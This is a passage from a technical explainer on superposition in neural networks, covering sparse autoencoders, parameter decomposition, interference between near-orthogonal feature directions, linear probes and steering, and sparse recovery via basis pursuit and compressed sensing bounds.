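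Till had proposed penalising the absolute cosine similarity between the learned directions. The penalty did not help in this experiment, because the four diagonals are at the same angles to one another as the four original directions. It sometimes made two learned directions collapse into one.

One commenter objected that the autoencoder had not failed, because it receives only points in a plane, and those points don't show which axes the experimenters started from. Another pointed out that when paired values are equal, every activation lies on a diagonal, so the pairs describe the data better. Anders agreed about that case.

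The L1 penalty also explains the result when values vary separately. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the autoencoder reconstructs every activation exactly, the average total activation is 1 with latents along the original directions and about 0.94 with latents along the diagonals, so the penalty favours the diagonals. But when 75 percent of inputs contain a single feature, the averages are about 0.63 and 0.77, and the penalty favours the original features. The pairs that persisted in that case are probably due more to poor optimisation than to the penalty, which Anders and colleagues blame. Till commented that many of the autoencoders had not found the best solution under their own training objective.

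Two sets of two features are also a special case, because there are as many pairs as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 features and 100 pairs, and Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the original features when each pair is that rare. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the known features in larger experiments on synthetic data.

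### Starting from the weights

Whether the diagonals count as features depends on how later layers use them, which can't be determined from the activations alone. Bushnaq therefore proposes first splitting the network's weights into simple circuits, then taking the directions those circuits read from and write to as the features.

If the next layer's weight matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), its first output is size and its second is the elephant reading. The matrix is the sum of two matrices, each of which keeps one row and has zeros in the other. These two parts must add up to the weights, but their readings don't have to add up to the activation, so size and elephant can both equal 1 without double counting.

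A matrix can be split in many ways, and parameter decomposition methods look for a split in which each input needs only a few simple parts. Shi and colleagues report that the earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some with superposition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call that method impractical because it needs so much computation and is sensitive to settings, and they offer a more scalable version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*.

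*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied another version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. About 10,000 of these were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

The method requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded subcomponents is partly or fully removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. This discourages narrow duplicates. If several subcomponents duplicated one mechanism and the method marked only one as needed on each input, some tests would leave the others switched on, and the output would be too large. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 in separate runs with between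 half and four times as many available. In transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation with sparse latents, the number in use grew with the number available.

Some of the subcomponents have overlapping roles. In one attention matrix, one subcomponent responds to the word "it" and another responds to words that often precede "is", such as "there" and "it". A decomposition of weights allows this overlap, though the example does not show that one direction is a sum of others. Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that some subcomponents carried out two unrelated computations, one when the reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. A subcomponent could merge bear and frog in this way because they lie at opposite ends of one line.

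The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71. Using only the subcomponents marked as needed raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which is about where the original model was after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The removal test also holds only partly. KL divergence, a measure of how much the outputs differ from the original model's, is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, but 25 after 160 steps.

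In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the methods have been demonstrated only on models of up to about 100 million parameters, and that nobody has tested against known answers whether they separate real connections from interference.

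Decomposing the weights can also fail when features always occur together. In the discussion under the announcement, one of the developers concedes that the method cannot separate two circuits that the model always uses together. This limit would apply to an attribute that only elephants have and that the model uses only when it uses the elephant feature, but not to size, which the model also uses for houses.

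## One linear readout for ten thousand features: near-orthogonality and interference

In the animal example, probes could only approximately read a thousand features from fifty dimensions. The size of the error depends on how many features are active, how much their directions overlap with the probe, and whether the overlaps cancel. The calculations below use a layer with d = 1,000 dimensions and n = 10,000 features, of which k = 20 are active on each input.

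### Signal and interference

Because h is a weighted sum of directions, the reading from a probe b_i is a weighted sum too:

b_i · h = f_i (b_i · w_i) + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (b_i · w_j).

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. Shi and colleagues add another term for any part of the activation that the features do not account for. Only active features contribute, so the interference has 20 terms when feature i is absent and 19 when it is present.

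In a tied readout, the probe for each feature is the feature's own direction, b_i = w_i. If all directions have length 1, the signal is f_i, and the interference depends on the cosine similarities between directions. Elhage and colleagues used a tied readout in their toy models, partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction corresponds to a feature.

### How much ten thousand directions must overlap

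The matrix WᵀW contains the inner products of all pairs of directions. If the directions have length 1, its diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to n, and so do its eigenvalues. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d equal eigenvalues share the total of n. The minimum is d × (n/d)² = n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap:

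Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d.

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1.5, and the triangle reaches it with its six entries of −0.5. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 90,000, or 9 per feature. Sets that reach the bound are called tight frames.

The largest squared overlap is at least the average over the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal. This gives the Welch bound on coherence:

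μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

Here it equals √(9,000 / 9,999,000), or about 0.030.

Random directions typically overlap by almost the same amount, as the coin-flip example showed. *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024) gives the typical size as 1/√d, or 0.032 for d = 1,000. The squared overlaps of 10,000 random directions therefore add up to about 100,000, only 11 percent above the minimum.

Ten thousand random directions form about 50 million pairs, and some overlap far more than is typical. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, prove that the largest overlap among n random directions in d dimensions approaches 2√(ln n / d) as n and d grow, which gives 0.19 here. Their more precise formula puts the median at about 0.18, more than five times the typical overlap. A careful arrangement of the directions could reduce the largest overlap much more than the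 typical one.

Elhage and colleagues also add up the squared overlaps for each feature i separately. A total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate w_i as strongly as feature i itself. Here the total is about 10 for every feature, but a linear readout may still work because the sum covers all 9,999 other features, and at most 20 of them are active at once.

### How the overlaps add up

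Squaring the interference gives a double sum, with a term f_j f_l (b_i · w_j)(b_i · w_l) for every pair of features j and l. If the values are uncorrelated and average zero, the terms with j ≠ l also average zero, and only the squares remain. Suppose each input has k = 20 randomly chosen active features, with values of +1 or −1 equally likely. With a tied readout, the mean square of the interference is then about k/d = 20/1,000, and its root-mean-square is about √(k/d) = 0.14.

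Twenty overlaps of the same typical size can produce much more interference if they don't cancel. If all are positive and all the values are 1, they add up to 20 × 0.032 ≈ 0.63. Interference from k terms grows in proportion to √k when their signs are random, but in proportion to k when they all have the same sign.

The estimate √(k/d) assumes that interference from the active features partly cancels, which depends on the data as well as the geometry. Suppose twenty features common in recipes all have small positive overlaps with the direction for wine. A recipe without wine that activates all twenty would give a wine reading of 0.63, even though each overlap is no larger than is typical for random directions. The estimate doesn't require statistical independence, since uncorrelated values with zero mean are enough. Values that are never negative do not average zero, so the cancellation must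 then come from overlaps with different signs.

The worst inputs cause far more interference than typical ones. Among 10,000 random directions, the 20 with the largest positive overlaps with a given probe have an average overlap of about 0.10. If exactly those 20 features are active, each with value 1, the interference is about 2, twice the signal from an active feature. A random set of 20 active features almost never produces that much, because 2 is about 14 times the root-mean-square interference.

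Overlaps between vectors in a trained model can be positive on average. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) measured the cosine similarities between token embeddings, the vectors that first represent words and word fragments, within each of 13 language models. The average was positive in every model, ranging from 0.02 in RoBERTa-base to 0.53 in DistilBERT. In the smallest GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, it was 0.27, and twenty overlaps of that size would add up to 5.4. These figures do not measure interference between features, because token embeddings are not feature directions. Luisto suggests that most token embeddings are mixtures of a smaller set of directions.

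Whether a typical interference of 0.14 is acceptable depends on how the reading is used. Suppose that active features have value 1, that a researcher counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, and that the interference follows a bell curve. On an average input, about 2 of the 9,980 absent features pass the threshold, along with nearly all of the 20 present ones. Each probe is correct more than 99.9 percent of the time, but one detection in eleven is false because features are so rarely present. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces false detections to about one per nine inputs, but the readout then misses a present feature on about one input in 27. If 100 features are active instead of 20, about 560 absent features pass the threshold of 0.5, which makes the readout almost useless.

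The bell curve is a reasonable approximation here. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) compared it with simulations of up to 4,096 random directions in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each setting. The predicted failure rates were closest to the simulated ones when failures were rare.

### Tied and optimised probes

The tied readout does badly when measured by squared error summed over all features. With 20 active values of +1 or −1, a readout that always returned zero would have a total error of 20. The tied readout's total is at least 180, and about 200 for random directions, because each of the 10,000 readings adds a small error.

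Other probes can have lower error, but by the earlier rank bound, their error is at least n − d times the variance of one feature value. The variance here is 20/10,000, so the minimum error is 18. Shi and colleagues show that for a tight frame, the tied readout's error is n/d times the minimum, which is ten times here.

In a tight frame, however, the optimal probes are the feature directions multiplied by d/n. A feature with value 1 then reads about 0.1, and the typical interference falls from 0.134 to 0.0134. Signal and interference shrink by the same factor, so it is no easier to tell which features are present. The total squared error still falls tenfold, because nearly all features are absent and smaller readings are closer to their true value of zero.

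Optimised probes help with detection when the directions are unevenly spread. Suppose the average cosine of 0.27 in GPT-2 came from a single component that all the vectors shared. Probes orthogonal to that component would remove this part of the interference and would need to be only 17 percent longer than tied probes to keep the signal at full strength.

### The width needed to serve every input

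Garg and colleagues require one set of directions and one set of probes to read every feature's value to within a tolerance ε, even on the worst inputs. They allow any input in which at most k of the n features are nonzero and all values lie between −1 and 1. For a fixed tolerance, they prove that a width of order k² log n is sufficient and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. The required width grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features but only logarithmically with the total number.

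To prove that k² log n is sufficient, they choose every entry of W as +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip.

1. The probability that a given pair of directions overlaps by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2).
2. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any of them overlaps by more than μ is less than n² exp(−dμ²/2). When d is larger than 4 ln n / μ², this is below 1, so some choice of signs keeps every overlap within μ.
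3. With tied probes and at most k active features, the interference is then at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps it within ε and gives a width of 4k² ln n / ε².

For 10,000 features, 20 active at once and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 59,000 dimensions. That is useless in practice, since 10,000 dimensions are enough to give every feature its own orthogonal direction. At d = 1,000, this argument fails for any arrangement of the directions, random or not, because the Welch bound makes μ at least 0.03, so kμ is at least 0.6 and exceeds the tolerance.

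The proof that a nearly quadratic width is necessary must cover all probes, not just tied ones. It starts by assuming the width is too small.

1. The matrix BᵀW has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1 because each probe must read its own feature. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon states that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. BᵀW must therefore have an entry off the diagonal that is larger than ε/k in size.
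2. The same argument applies to any group of n/(4k + 1) features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere this much. No large group of points is free of lines, so by Turán's theorem, a result about the number of lines in such graphs, there must be many of them. Some probe therefore interferes with at least 2k features.
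4. At least k of those 2k overlaps have the same sign. An input that activates those k features with value 1 produces interference greater than ε, which contradicts the guarantee.

The final step of the proof uses an input on which every overlap shifts the reading in the same direction. If such inputs never occur in the data, the proof does not rule out a smaller width.

The proof also requires ε to be greater than √(5k³/n), which is 2 in this example, so the theorem does not apply. With k = 20 and ε = 0.5, it would apply only to layers with more than 160,000 features. The lower bound contains an unspecified constant, so it describes how the width must grow but does not give a number of dimensions for a particular layer.

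Adding a threshold does not change how fast the required width grows. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for on-or-off features, where the reading only has to be above a threshold when the feature is present and below it when the feature is absent. The bound also covers probes followed by a constant shift and a ReLU, since an increasing function cannot separate readings that no threshold separates. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of h can work with a width that grows only linearly in k.

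A linear readout also needs far fewer dimensions if it can fail on some inputs. Vompa chooses the set of k active features first and then draws all the directions at random. Without noise, every reading is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

For a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, this gives about 2,300 dimensions instead of 59,000. The two results are compatible because the larger width lets one set of directions work for every possible set of twenty active features, while the smaller width lets a random set of directions work, on average, for at least 99 percent of those sets.

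Whether the smaller figure applies to a trained network again depends on the data. The sets of features active on real text are not a random sample of all possible sets, and training does not choose directions at random. If features that often occur together have overlapping directions, failures that are rare among all possible sets could be common on real inputs. Vompa acknowledges that feature directions in language models are not guaranteed to be uniformly random and calls the connection to these models speculative.

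### Directions that nearly coincide

Garg and colleagues extend the earlier "cat" and "happy" example to large sets of features. The features' directions can all be strongly aligned with one another, as long as each direction overlaps only slightly with the other features' probes.

A simplified version of their construction works in the 1,000-dimensional layer. Reserve two dimensions for orthogonal unit vectors u and v, and choose 10,000 random unit vectors c_i in the other 998. Then let

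w_i = c_i + 3u and b_i = c_i + 3v.

All the directions share the component 3u, so any two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The same is true of the probes, which share 3v. But u and v are orthogonal to each other and to every c_i, so b_i · w_j equals c_i · c_j. The signal is exactly f_i, and the interference is the same as for random directions in 998 dimensions.

With these directions scaled to length 1 and twenty features active at value 1, a tied readout has interference of about 18, while the right probes reduce the typical interference to 0.14. A researcher who measured only the angles between the directions, or used only a tied readout, would wrongly conclude that the features were hopelessly entangled.

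As with the two directions 30 degrees apart, the disadvantage is sensitivity to noise. Each probe has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own feature's direction, so if the directions have length 1, an error in the activation can be ten times as large in the reading. Garg and colleagues show that, in general, if no direction or probe is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's direction and its probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ², so a very small cosine requires a long direction or probe.

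This result also explains why the proof of the lower bound has to work with BᵀW. Overlaps between directions do not rule out an accurate readout, so it would not be enough to prove the easier claim that a large set of directions must contain many overlapping ones.

### Do exponentially many features fit?

One of the best-known arguments for superposition is that high-dimensional spaces contain exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. Elhage and colleagues support this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that any n points can be mapped into a space whose dimension is proportional to log n while nearly preserving the distances between them. Applying the lemma to n orthogonal unit vectors and the origin gives n nearly orthogonal vectors, because their lengths and the distances between them barely change.

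The number of nearly orthogonal directions depends heavily on the dimension, d, and the largest overlap allowed, μ. The coin-flip proof guarantees about exp(dμ²/4) of them. For μ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, that is only about 12, although the same space has room for 1,000 exactly orthogonal directions. Luisto notes that results of this type give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. With the same μ, the formula gives about 22 trillion at 12,288 dimensions, the width of GPT-3.

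Having 22 trillion nearly orthogonal directions does not necessarily mean having 22 trillion usable features, because an activation is a sum of several directions, and their overlaps can add up. When five features are active, overlaps of up to 0.1 keep the interference within 0.5. With ten active features, the overlaps must be at most 0.05 to stay within that limit, and the same formula guarantees only about 2,200 directions. With twenty, they must be at most 0.025, and the formula guarantees only seven directions. Both counts are far below the 12,288 orthogonal directions available without superposition.

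These small numbers are only what the pairwise argument guarantees, and a layer may hold many more features. If the readout only has to work with 99 percent probability for a set of twenty features chosen in advance, Vompa's formula allows about 10³¹ features at the same width. The claim that exponentially many features fit is therefore correct for a linear readout if the number active at once stays fixed as the layer grows. If the readout must work for every input, the lower bound implies that the number of features cannot grow exponentially while the number active at once also grows.

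Shi and colleagues point out that separating pairs of directions does not guarantee that their sums can be recovered. The ten directions in five dimensions described earlier are an extreme example, since they reach the Welch bound, yet four of them add up to zero.

### Probes and steering

Interference also affects how reliable a linear probe is. Researchers usually train and test a probe on the same kind of text, so a high score shows that interference is small for the combinations of features that are common in that text. It is weaker evidence about unusual combinations. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where one feature appears without the features that normally accompany it. Features such as "December" might contribute to the reading of a probe for Christmas, so the reading would be too low without them. Someone who wanted the probe to give a wrong reading could search for combinations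 with especially large interference.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to an activation to change the model's behaviour. This also causes interference, but from a single large value instead of many small ones. Adding αw_i changes the reading of feature j by α(b_j · w_i). With 10,000 random directions, tied probes and α = 5, the typical change is 0.16, but the readings of about 8 other features rise by more than 0.5. With α = 10, about 570 rise by that much. Whether these changes affect the model's behaviour depends on how later layers use the readings.

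Even when a probe reads a feature accurately, steering with it instead of the feature's direction can have much larger side effects. In the aligned construction, adding w_i raises the reading of feature i by 1 and barely affects the others. Adding b_i/10 also raises the reading of feature i by 1, but it raises every other reading by about 0.9 because the probes all share the component 3v.

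## Two features on opposite directions: co-occurrence and sparse recovery

The harm from interference depends on which features are active together. This is easiest to see in a one-dimensional layer, because the feature directions can stay fixed while only the data change.

### One pair of directions, three kinds of data

Shi and colleagues describe a one-dimensional layer in which two features have directions 1 and −1, the largest possible overlap, so h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature has value 1 on 5 percent of inputs (p = 0.05) and 0 on the rest. ReLU(h) reads out the first feature, and ReLU(−h) reads out the second.

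If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. If both are present, they cancel, and both readings are 0, the same as when neither is present. The readout is therefore wrong only when the features occur together.

A common score for a readout is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the feature value. A perfect readout scores 1, and a readout that always returns the feature's average scores 0. An on-off feature has variance p(1 − p), here 0.0475. If q is the share of inputs that contain both features, the mean squared error for each feature is q, so

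R² = 1 − q / (p(1 − p)).

| How the two features occur | Inputs with both | R² with ReLUs | R² of the best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.25% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Never together | 0% | 1 | 0.53 |
| Always together | 5% | −0.05 | 0 |

For independent features, q is p² and the formula becomes 1 − p/(1 − p). When the features always occur together, h is zero on every input and the ReLUs always return zero. This scores slightly below 0, which is the score for always returning the average of 0.05. No decoder can score above 0 here, because h never changes.

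The directions are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from co-occurrence. Statistical dependence does not by itself lower the score, since the mutually exclusive features are dependent and score best. The ReLU score is 1 − p/(1 − p) − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two values, so a positive correlation lowers the score and a negative correlation of equal size raises it by the same amount.

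A better decoder would hardly help with the independent features. When h is zero, both features are present only 0.3 percent of the time, so guessing that both are absent is very nearly the best choice.

The best linear readout does much worse than the ReLUs. For the first feature it is 0.05 + h/2, which gives 0.55 when only that feature is present and −0.45 when only the other is. A steeper slope would bring the first reading closer to 1 but push the second further below 0. The score is (1 − ρ)/2, so it is 0.5 for independent features, however rare they are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent from a layer. For example, the linear readout scores 0.53 on the mutually exclusive features, whose values two ReLUs recover perfectly.

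Instead of storing both features, a network could use the dimension for the first alone and always read the second as absent, for a total squared error of p. Storing both in opposite directions gives a total of 2q, which is smaller when fewer than half of the inputs with one feature also contain the other. Independent features with p = 0.05 easily meet this condition, since the total is 0.005 for storing both and 0.05 for storing only one.

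*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that the nonlinearity is just as important in larger layers. The paper assumes a tied readout and features that occur independently with probability p, and measures how much the readout lowers the squared error compared with always returning zero. A linear readout lowers it by at most order pd, which orthogonal directions already achieve, so overlapping directions have no advantage.

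The result changes if the readout cubes each reading, which reduces interference of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a reading of 1 unchanged. When features are very rare, with p below 1/d³, overlapping directions then lower the error by an amount of order pd³. The construction stores d³ features, so on average fewer than one is active at a time. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also prove that the improvement is at most of order d for any pattern of co-occurrence. They assume that feature strengths follow a distribution similar to a bell curve and don't depend on which features are present.

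### Basis pursuit

The two ReLUs are a special case of a sparse decoder. If the directions are known and h is exactly Wf, the obvious way to recover the values is to find the list that fits h with the fewest nonzero entries. Bruckstein and colleagues explain that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. With 10,000 features, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets of 20 features to try.

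Basis pursuit replaces the number of nonzero values with the sum of their absolute values:

minimise |f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_n| subject to Wf = h.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even with many thousands of unknowns. Minimising the sum of absolute values also tends to give sparse lists. For example, with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, every list of the form (1 + t, t, t) gives the activation (1, 0). The sum |1 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns (1, 0, 0).

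Basis pursuit can fail on the same three directions when two features are active. The values (2, 1, 0) have an absolute sum of 3, but (1, 0, −1) gives the same activation with a sum of 2. If feature values are never negative, adding that constraint to the program rules out (1, 0, −1), and (2, 1, 0) becomes the solution. For the opposite directions 1 and −1, the same program minimises f₁ + f₂ subject to f₁ − f₂ = h. Its solution is f₁ = ReLU(h) and f₂ = ReLU(−h), which is the readout above.

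When the activation contains noise, the list need not fit it exactly. A common version minimises

½‖h − Wf‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |f_n|),

where a larger λ favours sparser lists at the expense of fit. This also makes the estimates too small. If one feature with a direction of length 1 has value 1 and nothing else is active, the solution is 1 − λ.

Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy alternative. It picks the direction whose inner product with the activation is largest in absolute value and fits a value for it. It then subtracts that value times the direction from the activation, picks the direction that best matches what remains, and refits the values for all the directions picked so far. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a condition on the dictionary under which both this method and basis pursuit recover every sufficiently sparse list.

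### From coherence to restricted isometry

The coherence μ gives a simple guarantee for basis pursuit. If the number of active features satisfies

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

the correct list has the smallest absolute sum of all the lists that fit, so basis pursuit finds it. The same inequality guarantees, through the spark, that no other list with at most k nonzero values fits. Earlier work covered dictionaries made from two orthogonal bases, and Donoho and Elad extended it to general dictionaries. The proof for directions of length 1 is short.

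1. Any other list that fits has the form f + c, where c is nonzero and Wc = 0. Let C be the sum of the absolute values of c. Taking the inner product of Wc = 0 with w_i gives |c_i| ≤ μ(C − |c_i|), so no entry of c is larger than μC/(1 + μ).
2. Any k entries of c therefore add up to at most kμC/(1 + μ) in absolute value, which is less than C/2 when k satisfies the inequality.
3. Adding c to f can lower the absolute sum only at the k positions where f is nonzero, and by less than C/2 in total. At the other positions it raises the sum by more than C/2. The total is therefore larger than for f.

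If the 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions from the earlier example reached the Welch bound, their coherence would be 0.03 and the guarantee would cover up to 17 active features. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.18, so the guarantee covers only up to 3.

Basis pursuit works for many more active features than this. Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Exponential Bounds Implying Construction of Compressed Sensing Matrices, Error-Correcting Codes*, calculate guarantees for random directions at exactly this size. A random draw has at least a 50 percent chance of allowing basis pursuit to recover every list with up to 45 nonzero values. For up to 86 nonzero values, it recovers all but about one pattern in 10¹⁵. Their calculation is for an error-correcting code, but the mathematical problem is the same, with the unknown errors in place of the feature values.

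The coherence guarantee falls so far short because its proof allows for an input where every overlap is as large as the worst one and none of them cancel, but no such input exists for these directions.

The restricted isometry property avoids this because it concerns whole groups of directions. It requires Wf to be nearly as long as f whenever f is sparse enough. For a typical group of 20 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the squared length of Wf is between about 0.74 and 1.30 times the squared length of f. The largest cosine alone limits this ratio only to below 4.4 and gives no useful lower limit. If the property holds with a small enough distortion for all lists with up to 2k nonzero values, basis pursuit recovers every list with up to k nonzero values.

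Random directions usually have this property once d is of order k log(n/k). For any one group of k directions, the probability of a large distortion falls exponentially as d grows. There are at most about (2.7n/k)^k groups, and the logarithm of this count is roughly k ln(n/k) when n is much larger than k. If d is proportional to that logarithm, it is unlikely that any group is badly distorted.

The required width therefore grows almost linearly with k. A guarantee based on coherence requires d to grow as k², because the Welch bound keeps μ at about 1/√d or more when n is much larger than d, which limits the guarantee to about √d/2 active features. A single linear readout that serves every sparse input does need d to grow nearly as fast as k², but for basis pursuit the k² comes only from the method of proof.

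The order of growth alone does not determine how many active features a particular layer can handle. Setting d equal to k ln(n/k), with no constant in front, would suggest that 1,000 dimensions can handle about 280 active features out of 10,000. Donoho and Tanner derive more precise formulas for large systems, d > 2k ln(n/d) for nearly all patterns and d > 2ek ln(n/d) for every pattern, where e ≈ 2.718. Without their correction terms, these formulas give about 217 and 80 active features, still well above the 86 and 45 that Donoho and Tanner guarantee at this size.

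Recovery takes fewer dimensions when the values are known to be nonnegative. In another of Donoho and Tanner's calculations with 10,000 unknowns, about 4,300 dimensions are enough to recover roughly 1,200 nonzero values of either sign with a probability above 99.9 percent. If the nonzero values are known to be positive, about 3,500 dimensions are enough to recover slightly more of them.

### Average sparsity and simultaneous activity

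The recovery guarantees that hold for every list with at most k nonzero values don't depend on how often features occur or whether they are statistically independent. The only probability involved is the chance of drawing a good set of directions. The distribution of the features still matters in practice because it determines how often an input has more than k active features.

Suppose each of 10,000 features is active on one input in a thousand. An input then has 10 active features on average, however the features depend on each other. The table compares three ways the features could be distributed across inputs.

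| How the features occur | k = 0 | k above 17 | k above 45 | k above 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | under 0.01% | 1.4% | almost never | almost never |
| In 200 blocks of 50 that fire together | 82% | 18% | 18% | 1.7% |
| Exactly one from each of ten groups of 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the features are independent, k stays close to 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. It exceeds 17, the limit of the coherence guarantee at the Welch bound, on 1.4 percent of inputs. It exceeds 45 on about one input in 10¹⁶.

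If the features come in blocks of 50 that are always present or absent together, and the blocks are independent of one another, inputs still average 10 active features. But about 82 percent of inputs have none, 16 percent have 50, and the remaining 1.7 percent have 100 or more. The coherence guarantee then covers only the inputs with no active features. A single block of 50 exceeds the limit of 45 for recovering every pattern but is below the limit of 86 for recovering nearly every pattern. Two blocks exceed both limits.

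The ten groups extend the mutually exclusive pair to many features. The features are strongly dependent, because each one rules out 999 others. This dependence is better for sparse recovery than independence, because k is exactly 10 on every input, so even the coherence guarantee covers all inputs if the directions are close enough to the Welch bound.

Variation in k also affects linear readouts. With random directions and signs that cancel on average, the typical interference, √(k/d), is 0.10 for 10 active features, 0.22 for 50 and 0.32 for 100.

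The blocks are a problem only for a decoder that treats the 50 features in each block as separate unknowns. If the features in a block are always active together, each with value 1, the block acts as one feature whose direction is the sum of the 50 directions. With random directions, the 200 block sums are almost certainly linearly independent in 1,000 dimensions, so linear probes can read every block exactly, no matter how many are active. A decoder can therefore exploit dependence between features if its designer knows about it. Treating features as a block fails for the pair on opposite directions, because their directions sum to zero.

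A guarantee for nearly every pattern also assumes that the directions are unrelated to the patterns in the data. The blocks produce only 200 patterns of 50 active features, and a random set of directions would almost certainly allow recovery of all of them. But training may give features that occur together similar or opposite directions, and then the patterns that are hard to recover could be common ones.

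### "Features are sparse, so compressed sensing recovers them"

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover sparse lists from few linear measurements, and interpretability researchers often use it to argue that the features in a layer are recoverable. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. If a network represents features linearly and at most k of them are active, sparse coding can recover their values when d exceeds some constant multiple of k log(n/k).

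They support the claim of linearity partly with images. Adding a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gives approximately its activation for a picture of both. They also cite a theorem about networks trained to classify images, but acknowledge that it assumes as many features as dimensions. The theorem therefore does not cover layers with more features than dimensions, the layers that need compressed sensing.

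The argument requires a limit on how many features are active on each input, and the blocks of 50 show that low average activity does not guarantee one. Researchers can't directly count the active features in a trained model. The number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder depends on how strongly training penalises activity, so it is not an independent measurement.

The argument also assumes that the directions are known. Klindt and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for neural networks and propose learning the directions from activations, a separate problem with its own conditions. The directions must also have the restricted isometry property or something similar. If an animal's direction is the sum of its attributes' directions, these directions are linearly dependent, so they don't have the property once k is large enough to include the animal and all its attributes. Shi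 and colleagues point out that the directions don't have to be random, but anyone applying the theorem to a trained network must check that its directions have the required property.

Finally, something has to carry out the decoding. Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. One standard method for nonnegative values starts with a list of zeros and repeats the step

f ← ReLU(f + sWᵀ(h − Wf) − sλ),

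where s is a small step size. Each repetition works out how far Wf is from the activation, compares the difference with every direction and corrects the values accordingly. The correction allows active features to explain away one another's interference. Because f starts at zero, the first step is just ReLU(sWᵀh − sλ), a set of linear probes followed by a constant shift and a ReLU. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has this form too, with weights and shifts that it learns, and it stops after one step.

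No encoder of that form can match a sparse decoder on the three directions at 120 degrees. When at most two features are active and values are nonnegative, the activation determines the values exactly. Suppose a probe b₁ with a shift and a ReLU recovered the first feature's value on all these inputs. Its output would have to rise by 1 whenever f₁ rises by 1, so b₁ · w₁ = 1. While the first feature is active, the output would also have to stay the same when either of the others changes, so b₁ · w₂ = b₁ · w₃ = 0. These three inner products add up to 1, but they must add up to 0 because the three directions add up to zero, so no such probe exists.

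*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot achieve optimal recovery, even where compressed sensing shows that recovery is possible. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap because the encoder replaces a separate search for each activation with one learned function. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and well enough trained to return an optimal list for every activation.

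The lower bound that Garg and colleagues prove applies to the network's next layer as well as to the encoder, because their neurons usually have the same form. Several layers could in principle carry out several steps of the method above, but the method stores n running estimates between steps, and a layer in superposition has fewer than n dimensions. However, a network only needs to recover the values that its next computation uses, accurately enough for that computation, on the inputs that actually occur. The theorems about recovering every value therefore don't determine what a network can do with features in superposition.

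Theorems about the gap don't establish how much the encoder matters in practice, but Klindt and colleagues report that encoders with an extra hidden layer recover sparse values better and produce more interpretable latents. This suggests that the simple encoder is an important limitation.

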